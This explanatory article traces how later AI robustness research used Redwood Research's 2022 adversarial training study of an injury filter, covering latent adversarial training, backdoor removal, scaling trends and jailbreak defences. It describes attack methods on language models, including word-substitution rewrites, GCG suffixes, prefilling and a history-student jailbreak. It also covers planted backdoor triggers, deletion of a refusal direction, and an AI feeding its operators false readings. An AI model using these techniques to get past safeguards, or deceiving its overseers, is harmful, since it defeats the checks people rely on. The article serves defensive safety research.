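# How later AI robustness research used Daniel Ziegler's 2022 adversarial training study

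## The 2022 study and what its authors concluded

Adversarial training aims to make machine-learning models fail less often. Developers search for inputs that a model gets wrong, train the model on those inputs with the correct answers, and then search again. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and eleven colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), used this technique to try to build a text filter that would never let a description of an injury through. They fell well short of that goal. The filter became roughly twice as hard to attack, while its error rate on ordinary text did not change. Some later researchers have cited the result as a reason to train on a model's internal states, while others have cited it as support for adversarial training with stronger attacks and larger models.

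*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) uses "high-stakes reliability" to mean avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the task well. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe when they look closely at an example, but cannot look at every example. A company might pay labellers to check tens of thousands of outputs during training but be unable to check hundreds of millions afterwards. The model has to get the rare cases right without supervision, including cases that its ordinary training data never contained.

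Two properties of a model matter for this goal, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Adversarial robustness is how well the model performs on inputs someone chose to make it fail. In-distribution reliability is how rarely it fails on inputs drawn at random from the kind of data its developers built it for.

### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth that introduced no injuries. An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, to a person or an animal. Illness and death counted, and so did a sentence revealing that an earlier injury was worse than the reader had thought. The team chose this task because non-experts could recognise a failure and small models could do it. But no program could check the answers, so people had to label the examples.

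The system used two models, a generator and a classifier. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo language model that the team had trained further on fan fiction, proposed a fourth sentence. The classifier, a 304-million-parameter model from the DeBERTa V3 family, scored how likely the sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The team trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious, and counted every "Unsure" label as an injury to make the classifier more cautious.

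The team mainly wanted to avoid false negatives, which are harmful texts that the classifier passes as safe. They used a conservative threshold, rejecting any text to which the classifier assigned even a slight chance of harm. The lowest threshold that left the quality of the stories nearly intact was about 0.2%. At that level the filter rejected half or more of the generator's proposals, but human raters still preferred the filtered sentence in slightly over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The loss may be this small only in fiction, since a story can continue in so many ways. Ziegler told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that he would expect the same caution to reduce quality more on tasks with less freedom.

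### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors worked unaided. They typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that displayed the classifier's score, and could submit any text that they judged to describe an injury and that scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples. In the second round, GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, paraphrased the contractors' texts, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier rated as safe. This added 12,514 examples, though labellers found an injury in only about a fifth of them.

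The third round introduced tool-assisted rewrites, in which contractors used software to edit a snippet that already contained an injury. The software highlighted in yellow the words that most influenced the classifier's score. Clicking on a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. In one logged attack, a line about searching a building full of bodies initially scored 67%. After 23 minutes and dozens of substitutions, which turned the binoculars into a rifle and the building into a maze, it scored 0.2%. The round added 4,904 examples.

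Ziegler and colleagues also tried automated red-teaming, using software, often another language model, to find inputs that make a model misbehave. They rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the snippet was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, and the language model kept producing similar text, so they dropped the approach.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new attacks added. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the total at 166,210, so any gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount. Contractors then attacked the classifiers again. The table shows the average time they needed to find one successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

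| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The increase without the tool is a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. An earlier abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* called it a "tripling", and that wording remains in the programme of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, and in the ML Anthology's record. In the published version, Ziegler and colleagues corrected this to a doubling and gave the times in minutes. The interval includes a tripling, but that figure has been superseded.

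A doubling is modest protection when the attack still takes less than an hour. Two other findings were more encouraging. First, the final classifier caught most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions, while attacks that beat the final classifier beat the earlier ones nearly as often. Training therefore seems to have fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. Second, the successful attacks became milder, though this finding rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The worst snippet that got past the original classifier involved a character who had plainly lost a hand, while the worst that got past the final one only implied that somebody's father had died. The change may reflect the contractors more than the model, since a member of the research team, using the same tool, got a character's exploding heart past the filter in about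 an hour.

### The retrospective

On 17 September 2022 Ziegler published a reassessment under his username, dmz, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) said that the team's first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They had not built a classifier that withstood attack, and they did not think they had produced a clean negative result either, because poor choices in their training process could explain the failure. Ziegler had told Filan in August that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

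A follow-up analysis supports the second half of that verdict. The team tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, this time with the cut-off at 50% instead of 0.2%. It passed more than 99% of them as safe, even though 79% of the rewrites in its training data were labelled injurious. The classifier had failed to fit its own attack data. It did catch most of these attacks at the 0.2% threshold, so training must have raised their scores slightly, but not enough for the classifier to recognise them as injuries. Ziegler put this down to small models and only about 6,000 adversarial examples. If he is right, the experiment is little evidence of how adversarial training affects a model that can fit the attack data.

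In the other follow-up, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

dmz then proposed changes, under the label "informed speculation". The first was to train on the most egregious failures. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the contractors sensibly drifted to the border of the definition. A typical submission has one character remark that another made throat-slitting look easy the day before. A classifier that has seen thousands of such hints has had little practice with exploding eyes. Paying contractors for egregiousness, and giving them tools suited to it, would have put the worst cases into the training data.

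Ziegler also wanted to retrain the classifier far more often. The team had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tools, so a contractor who found a trick that worked could keep using it. If the team collected attacks in many small batches and retrained after each one, old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to look for new ones. He suspected that, without frequent retraining, the classifier had partly learned to recognize the attacks by their style.

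The remaining proposal would change the task so that causing a catastrophe requires competence. In the injury task, a model could fail because it didn't understand the story. A larger model would have understood more and scored better, but Ziegler thought this would have taught the team little about alignment. The disasters that worried him require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false readings. A system able to do that should also be able to refrain, given the right incentives. To imitate this, he suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator to avoid them instead of filtering its output. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it could not write a vivid injury. He had made a related point to Filan, that the true definition of catastrophe should be narrow and training should enforce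 a wider one as a safety margin. The project had used the same broad definition for both, so its tests were full of ambiguous cases.

These proposals address different problems. More egregious examples and faster retraining might have made the injury classifier more robust, and researchers could have tested that on the existing task. The demand for competence sets a different standard for progress, by which even a much better injury classifier might have been little progress.

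Readers of the forum mostly welcomed the correction. Nathan Helm-Burger thought it overcorrected and was unfair to what the team had achieved; he still saw the classifier as a useful step towards a generator that avoids violence by itself. Oliver Habryka, reviewing the post later, called the project reasonable and praised the authors for saying "oops" in public. Quintin Pope raised a technical objection. He gave Thomas's exploding-eyes example to GPT-3, which missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he wasn't surprised a different model succeeded, since he had built the example to fool one particular classifier, and that a model should be judged by how easily an attacker with the same tools can break it. Pope had shown that changing how a model is used can remove a failure, but neither of them had tried to attack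 the step-by-step version.

Another reader, Rubi Hudson, asked why the team was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. dmz answered that trying them would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team would learn faster in simpler settings. Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising routes to high-stakes reliability. It moved to small tasks in which a program can check for the catastrophe, where it planned to study whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones and how often a model needs updating. It also wanted to try relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker can specify a stand-in for an input instead of producing an actual one. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input, is one form of this.

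### Three kinds of connection

Later work can relate to the study in three ways. It may cite the study as evidence, for instance to argue that adversarial training on text leaves failures behind. It may reuse the adversarial datasets, all of which Ziegler and colleagues made public, and so depend on the study's data whether or not the new researchers agree with its conclusions. Or it may be parallel work, which resembles the study but neither cites it nor uses its data.

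Similar methods are weak evidence that the 2022 study influenced later work. In 2019, Emily Dinan and colleagues had people write attacks on an offensive-speech classifier and then trained the classifier on them. Ziegler and colleagues name that project as the closest to their own approach. A later team that hardens a chatbot against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse) could have taken the method from that project or from the older literature on images. So could a team trying to remove a backdoor (also called a trojan), which is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Only a citation or a shared dataset links such work to the 2022 study, and a citation may only be an entry in a list of related papers.

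## The study as a reason to train on a model's internal states

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 study and reuses its data. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and his three colleagues begin with the problem that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Developers therefore find some failures, train against those, and release the model with the rest. In a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper described this as a gap between the failures developers identify and the ones they don't foresee. He wanted to shrink the gap and estimate its size.

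Their remedy is to disturb the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, and train it to answer correctly anyway. This replaces the search for inputs that make the model fail. Inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than raw text does, so disturbing them might cause a failure that no known input triggers.

Casper and colleagues cite the 2022 study for one finding, that the trained classifiers stayed "somewhat vulnerable" to the method that had produced their training attacks. This is fair, since contractors with the rewriting tool could still beat the final classifier. But the finding only partly supports their main argument, that adversarial training fails on attacks unlike those in the training data, because the 2022 classifiers failed on new attacks of the kind they were trained on. In a reassessment, dmz also offers a simpler explanation for these failures,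 which is that the classifier had barely learned its training attacks.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Ziegler, provided better evidence for the complaint. They planted a backdoor in a language model and found that adversarial training could strengthen it.

### The two objectives

Both kinds of training pit an attacker against the model. Ordinary adversarial training solves

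$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i+\delta_i)),\ y_i\big)\qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

and latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)\qquad \text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

$x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ is its correct answer. The formulas split the network at a chosen layer. The lower part, $f$, has weights $\theta_1$ and turns the input into activations. The upper part, $g$, has weights $\theta_2$ and turns those activations into an output. $\theta$ stands for both sets of weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the output is. The attacker picks the disturbance $\delta_i$ that maximizes the loss, and the developer then adjusts $\theta$ to minimize that worst-case loss. The size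 of the disturbance, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, can be at most $\epsilon$.

The only difference between the formulas is that $\delta_i$ changes the input in the first and the activations output by the lower layers in the second.

Researchers usually find $\delta_i$ by projected gradient descent, in which they repeatedly take a small step in the direction that most increases the loss and pull the result back inside the cap if it has gone too far. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so "ordinary" adversarial training in a comparison of this kind changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its text. Redwood had instead paid people to write whole new sentences.

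Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks. Any change to the input changes the activations, and a latent attacker can make that change directly, without finding an input that causes it. A model that withstood every possible change to its activations would therefore withstand every input too. But an attacker who can change the activations without limit always succeeds, and limiting the change to $\epsilon$ removes the guarantee, because a strange enough input may change the activations by more than that.

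### Where the idea came from

This method predates the 2022 study. In 2018, Swami Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained image networks with adversarial perturbations layer by layer, and from 2019 onwards several groups perturbed the embeddings of language models. In alignment research, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger each wrote about relaxed forms of adversarial training in 2019.

The name "latent adversarial training", in this context, comes from the title of a forum post by Jermyn (29 June 2022). Jermyn imagined two models, an Agent and a Surgeon. The Agent processes an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's internal state that makes the Agent perform badly, and training updates the Agent to perform well despite the change. He was thinking of an Agent that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody could construct that input, but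 the Surgeon would only have to find and change the part of the internal state that triggers the misbehavior.

Jermyn saw that the Surgeon needs limits. If it can alter the final layer, it can force the model to output any word, and the model learns nothing from the training. He proposed keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A commenter objected that the last limit could defeat the purpose, since flipping the cryptographic switch might take one large change, and suggested limiting the total change while letting the Surgeon distribute it freely. Later researchers did roughly this by capping the overall size of the disturbance.

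Another reader, Jozdien, asked whether the training would push the Agent to scramble its internals until the Surgeon could no longer find anything. Jermyn conceded that it would create some pressure to do so. He also thought the method would not work on a model that had already learned robust deception, so developers would have to apply it from the start.

His post does not mention the Redwood study. Casper and colleagues, who thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts, took a piece of evidence and a test from Ziegler and colleagues.

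### The test on the injury data

For that test, Casper and colleagues trained a classifier from the same DeBERTa family on the 2022 injury data. They also planted eight backdoors by adding eight mislabeled sentences to the data, each repeated 250 times. Four described people coming to harm but were labeled "non-injurious", and four were harmless, including one about a robot doctor who heals the reader, but were labeled "injurious". The researchers then tried to make the classifier more robust without using examples of the failures they hoped to fix. For LAT, they disturbed layer 3 of the network's 24 layers. They tested the resulting classifiers on the planted sentences and on the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written.

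Methods can't be compared on robustness alone, because a method can gain robustness by losing clean performance, meaning accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Casper's team therefore plotted robustness against clean performance for many training runs. The runs that no other run beats on both measures form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. One method dominates another if it is more robust at every level of clean performance.

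LAT outperformed ordinary adversarial training by about 1% on the injury task and by 68% on two of the measures in the image experiments.

A gain of 1% is some evidence that LAT did no harm here, but only weak evidence of an advantage, partly because the team tried LAT at different depths on this same task and used layer 3, which gave the best results. Ordinary adversarial training has no layer to choose, so its score could not benefit from this kind of selection.

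The gain also doesn't show whether LAT would have worked better for Redwood than its own method, because LAT was compared with training on perturbed embeddings, not with training on contractors' attacks. No one wrote new attacks against the LAT classifier. The test attacks were several years old by publication and had been written against other classifiers, so LAT has no result for attack time, Redwood's main measure.

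The scoring also differs. To compare layers, Casper and colleagues used ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen injurious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. ROC-AUC averages over every possible threshold, so a classifier could improve it without catching any of the harmful texts that score below Redwood's conservative threshold.

Casper and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot from Meta with 7 billion parameters, gave mixed results. They first trained it on a blend of good and bad text with eight keyword backdoors, then on good text alone, with LAT disturbing layer 4 of 32. LAT removed the backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset, but worse on another with the same backdoors. Every method they tried, including LAT, left a backdoor more firmly embedded than before under some settings. They report that LAT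 is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more work to set up, and that they know of no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

### Aiming the disturbance

In the original method the attacker only wants the model to do badly, in any way at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Casper was one of the senior authors. For each harmful request $x_i$ they collected a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$, and their attacker solves

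$$\min_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\ \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

so it looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then pushes the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer while the disturbance is in place. The team disturbed four layers at once, each with its own cap, and only at the positions of the prompt. To stop the model from forgetting how to be useful, they mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised it for drifting from its original predictions.

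The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B, except in the last row, which shows the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| | As released | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbed embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
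| AutoPrompt (automatic search for trigger words) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (automatic search for a nonsense suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot (a long run of bad examples) with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The true success rates may be lower still, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. The MMLU score fell by about two and a half points. The last column adds two techniques at once, so it cannot show how much LAT contributed. The Llama-2 experiments do separate them, and there the combination resisted attacks better on average than disturbed embeddings alone. The team still got instructions for a petrol bomb out of the Llama-3 model by posing as a history student.

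Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model on attack strings found by automatic search. Their method did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Most of the saving comes from replacing a search over words with small numerical steps, and little of it from working on inner layers. By their count, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while training with disturbed embeddings used 9 times as much, with or without LAT.

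The backdoor results are more striking. The team took five language models that other researchers had backdoored and tried to remove the backdoors using direct preference optimisation (DPO), both with and without LAT. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored how safe the answers were when the trigger was present. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", the score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with DPO and LAT. DPO with LAT also scored higher than DPO alone on the other four models, and in one of them DPO alone had made the backdoor worse.

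This solves only part of the problem in *Sleeper Agents*, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest it is a solution. Their defender didn't know the triggers, but did know roughly what the hidden behaviour was and trained on harmful text of that kind. Casper was originally worried about failures that nobody had foreseen, whereas a targeted attacker needs someone to specify the failure first.

A third set of experiments tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. When the researchers retrained the models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material, those treated without LAT regained an average of 74.7% of their lost performance, compared with 59.9% for those treated with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there. The researchers say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the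 circuitry behind bad behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite the 2022 study three times, first as an example of progress through adversarial training, then as one entry in a list of robustness methods, and finally as evidence that language models keep harmful capabilities despite such training. The last use stretches the study's findings, because a classifier that misses an injury has failed to learn something rather than kept a harmful skill. Sheshadri and colleagues use none of the injury data.

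### What later researchers found

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied what LAT does inside a model. Earlier work had shown that a chatbot's tendency to refuse lies mostly along one direction in its activations. Anyone who has the weights can find that direction by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If they then delete it from every layer, the model mostly stops refusing. The team expected LAT to spread refusal across more directions and make it harder to delete.

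LAT instead concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. In Llama-2-7B-chat after LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of that difference, compared with 54% in the standard model. After an attacker deleted each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the standard model 20.4%, and a model trained with disturbed embeddings 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so LAT may be no worse than standard safety training against this attack, but it is clearly worse than the simpler method of disturbing embeddings. Jozdien had feared that such training would scramble a model's internals, but in this case it left them more orderly and refusal easier to remove. The result covers one small model and one attack, and Abbas and colleagues used the untargeted version of LAT.

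Another criticism, from *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025), is that targeted LAT searches only within a fixed distance of the model's normal activations, and so assumes that the dangerous states lie within that distance. Their alternative has no such limit. It trains the first third of the network to find new internal versions of a malicious instruction that still produce harm, and the middle third to make those versions harmless, alternating between the two. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, this cut the success rate of one automatic jailbreak from 57.1% to 1.5%. On a task modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, it also cut insecure code from a backdoored model by 73 percentage points. They compared it with several other defences but not with LAT, so their objection to LAT rests on reasoning alone.

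*MixAT* (2025) found that models trained only on numerical disturbances, or only on a limited supply of written attacks, generalise poorly to other attacks, and that training on both works better. This suggests that disturbing a model's internals supplements written attacks like Redwood's but does not replace them.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds a correction step after training, because this kind of training tends to make models refuse harmless requests too. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by generating the attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons, and by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

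The most interesting change is in the training data. Earlier LAT work used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples, alongside 150,000 or more harmless ones. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality and no harmful examples. The attacker perturbs the model's activations to make it endorse a bad trait, and the model is trained to keep endorsing the good one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes the same approach, with statements from a public bank of personality questionnaires. This approach returns to Casper's original aim, since none of the harmful requests in the tests appeared in training.

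By 2026 LAT had also become a standard component. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements it from the published recipe with a cap of 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it with a cap of 2.0 to stop models from leaking private information. The two caps aren't comparable because the scale of activations varies by model and layer, and researchers still choose the cap, $\epsilon$, by trial and error.

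Abbas and colleagues cite both Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues, as do Easley and Farquhar, but neither team lists the 2022 Redwood study in its references.

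## The study as support for adversarial training with stronger attacks and larger models

Howe, Zajac and colleagues at FAR AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, cited the 2022 study as a hopeful sign for adversarial training. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), they noted that better attacks get past simple defences such as paraphrasing a prompt or filtering out improbable text, and wrote that adversarial training "shows more promise". The 2022 study supports this only in part. Redwood did make a classifier harder to beat, but it never tested paraphrasing or filtering as defences, so its results don't show which of the three works best.

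Ziegler and colleagues had themselves asked for stronger attacks and larger models. They expected that a larger classifier would do much better but still leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", because even the best models of 2022 misunderstood many things that people understand.

### Thirty rounds instead of three

Howe's team built its classifiers from Pythia, a family of open language models that differ in size but share their training data and procedure. The classifiers were trained on four easy tasks, which were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. Two automatic attacks added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. One tried random tokens until the attack worked, while the other, GCG, used the model's gradients to choose them.

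Adding tokens to the end of a spam email doesn't make it legitimate, so the correct label stays the same and nobody has to label the attacks. The team also counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had been right beforehand. This excludes most ordinary classification errors from the count of successful attacks, which the injury study could not do.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only slightly harder to attack, and not consistently. Starting from a different checkpoint of the same model could change its robustness as much as a tenfold increase in size. The effect of size was clearer with adversarial training. The team first trained models of 7.6 to 909 million parameters on 2,000 clean examples each. Then, for up to 30 rounds, it attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to the training data, and trained again. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds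 and seemed to plateau at a higher level of robustness.

The most encouraging result came when the team trained models on random tokens and tested them on GCG, an attack the models had not seen. For models with more than about 100 million parameters, GCG's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds. Even for the best of the smaller models, it was still near 70% after ten rounds.

This schedule resembles the frequent retraining that Redwood Research had wished for in its retrospective. Thirty rounds of 200 attacks make 6,000 in total. Redwood's contractors wrote about as many by hand, but Redwood delivered them in three rounds. But Howe's team did not try giving a model the same attacks in fewer rounds, so the experiment can't show how much the frequent retraining contributed.

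Redwood's injury classifier had 304 million parameters and still failed to fit its attack data, so the 100-million-parameter mark doesn't explain Redwood's trouble either. Learning to ignore ten meaningless tokens is much easier than learning that a sentence about a bandage implies a wound.

### The published version

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters in the version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025. They also added Qwen2.5, a more modern model family, along with new tasks and a third attack. They made the training attacks stronger from round to round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

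These results support adversarial training, but they weaken the case for using larger models. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training than small ones, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total to reach the same robustness. Where larger models started with an advantage, it persisted but did not grow.

The finding about unseen attacks reversed in the second version. When the team again trained on random tokens and tested on GCG, small models gained more than large ones. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while large models gained little. The two versions differ in several ways, including the amount of clean training data (2,000 examples in the first and 20,000 in the second), and any of these might explain the change. The 100-million threshold is not reliable until someone finds out which difference caused it.

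Ziegler suspected that the injury classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, and another experiment by the FAR AI team is relevant to this. The team trained Pythia models on attack strings placed at the end of a text, then tested them with the string in other positions. When the string was 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it was at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust. Much of what the models had learned evidently depended on where the attack usually appeared.

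Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let $D$ be the computation a defender spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the computation an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the team's logarithmic plots the trend is close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A \approx c\,D^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

where $c$ and $s$ depend on the model. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its spending to double the attacker's. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied, so attackers had the advantage. Larger models raised the whole line, however, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would cost more than defending it. This is an extrapolation from spam filters and similar classifiers, and the authors present it as a possibility.

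The published version no longer cites the 2022 study, but it thanks Daniel Ziegler for a conversation that helped to focus an earlier version on how robustness scales. His influence on this work is therefore better documented than the reference list suggests, and it came through that conversation as well as the injury classifier.

### Automated attackers and the problem of labels

Howe's attacks needed no human labels because they did not change the meaning of the text. Redwood wanted attacks of any kind, which is why its own attempt at automated red-teaming failed. Ziegler and colleagues explain in an appendix that rewarding a language model for writing an injury the classifier misses requires something that can recognise the injury. If the language model could do that better than the classifier, the team could use its knowledge to build a better classifier. Using disagreement between two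 classifiers instead worked poorly, but the team collected no rigorous data on it, so the failure is weak evidence against automated attackers in general.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that others train an attacker to imitate human attacks or find better ways to train one by reinforcement learning. For the latter, they cited Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had used language models to attack other language models in work posted in February 2022, before Ziegler's study. Later research that builds on Perez's method is therefore not based on Ziegler's.

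### One forbidden topic

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compare their work with the 2022 study at length. They call their work "quite similar" because both teams wanted a system that never fails, and add that neither succeeded. Wang and Hughes's team tried to stop a chatbot from giving useful help with one task, making a bomb, while leaving its other abilities intact. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave accurate, specific instructions that went well beyond an encyclopedia's description.

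Wang's team used people instead of an automatic grader to judge the answers, because a developer could use the grader as the filter and get a perfect score without making anything safe. Redwood's attacker had failed for much the same reason.

One of the defences was adversarial training. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, a public benchmark of attacks on chatbots. The team made three versions of the model, each with a different share of attacks in its training data. The training was static, meaning that the team did not search for new attacks as the model learned, whereas R2D2, the training method published with HarmBench, does. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

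| | Before training | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 4.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks that a language model kept revising | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A differently worded request | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Automatic search for a suffix | 100 | 97 | 51 | 0 |

After training, the familiar attacks unsurprisingly stopped working, since some of the known attacks in the test also came from HarmBench and the revised ones resembled them. But a request that the researchers had worded differently still worked. The version trained on the most attack data did worst on that request, though the team graded only ten answers per model, too few to rank the models reliably. The automatic search produced only one borderline answer from the same version.

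The result fits Redwood's worry that a model may learn particular attacks instead of what it is supposed to avoid. But it isn't a test of Redwood's method. Wang and colleagues note that they used more powerful models as classifiers than Redwood did, and that they did not have people repeatedly attack and retrain the model.

Their work with those classifiers suggests that larger models may not solve the problem. A HarmBench filter running on GPT-4o was far more capable than the other existing filters they tested, and it caught the differently worded request when the others mostly failed to. But an attack aimed at the GPT-4o filter defeated it completely, while doing less damage to the weaker filters. The team concluded that greater capability had brought a new vulnerability.

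Their own filter, also based on GPT-4o, worked through a checklist before giving a verdict. It caught 320 of 321 known attacks, and the remaining one consistently got past it. Because the filter output only yes or no, its developers could not catch the last attack by lowering a cut-off, as Redwood might have done.

### Anthropic's filters

Three members of that team, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, also worked on the most extensively attacked filter of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

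Perez and three other co-authors, Samuel Bowman, Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan, had read drafts of Redwood's study, which thanks them. But the Anthropic team credits its automated attacks to Perez's 2022 work and does not mention Redwood's injury classifier when describing its method. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor system, does not mention the classifier among related work either. Redwood's and Anthropic's systems are best treated as parallel work.

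They do address Redwood's labelling problem. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for each category, so most examples come with a label. Other programs translate the examples, paraphrase them or disguise them with known jailbreaks, and the label still applies as long as the meaning is unchanged. But the meaning can change, as it did in most of the GPT-3 paraphrases that Redwood kept.

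| | Injury filter, 2022 | Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 prototype | Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Snippets that people labelled, with attacks by people and GPT-3 paraphrases | Synthetic text and automated attacks, with ordinary harmless text | Synthetic text |
| Cost in refusals | About 25% of harmless snippets | About 44% of Claude's traffic | 0.05% of Claude's traffic |
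| Human attacks | One success per 26 minutes with the rewriting tool | None answered all ten test questions in an estimated 4,720 hours | One serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours |

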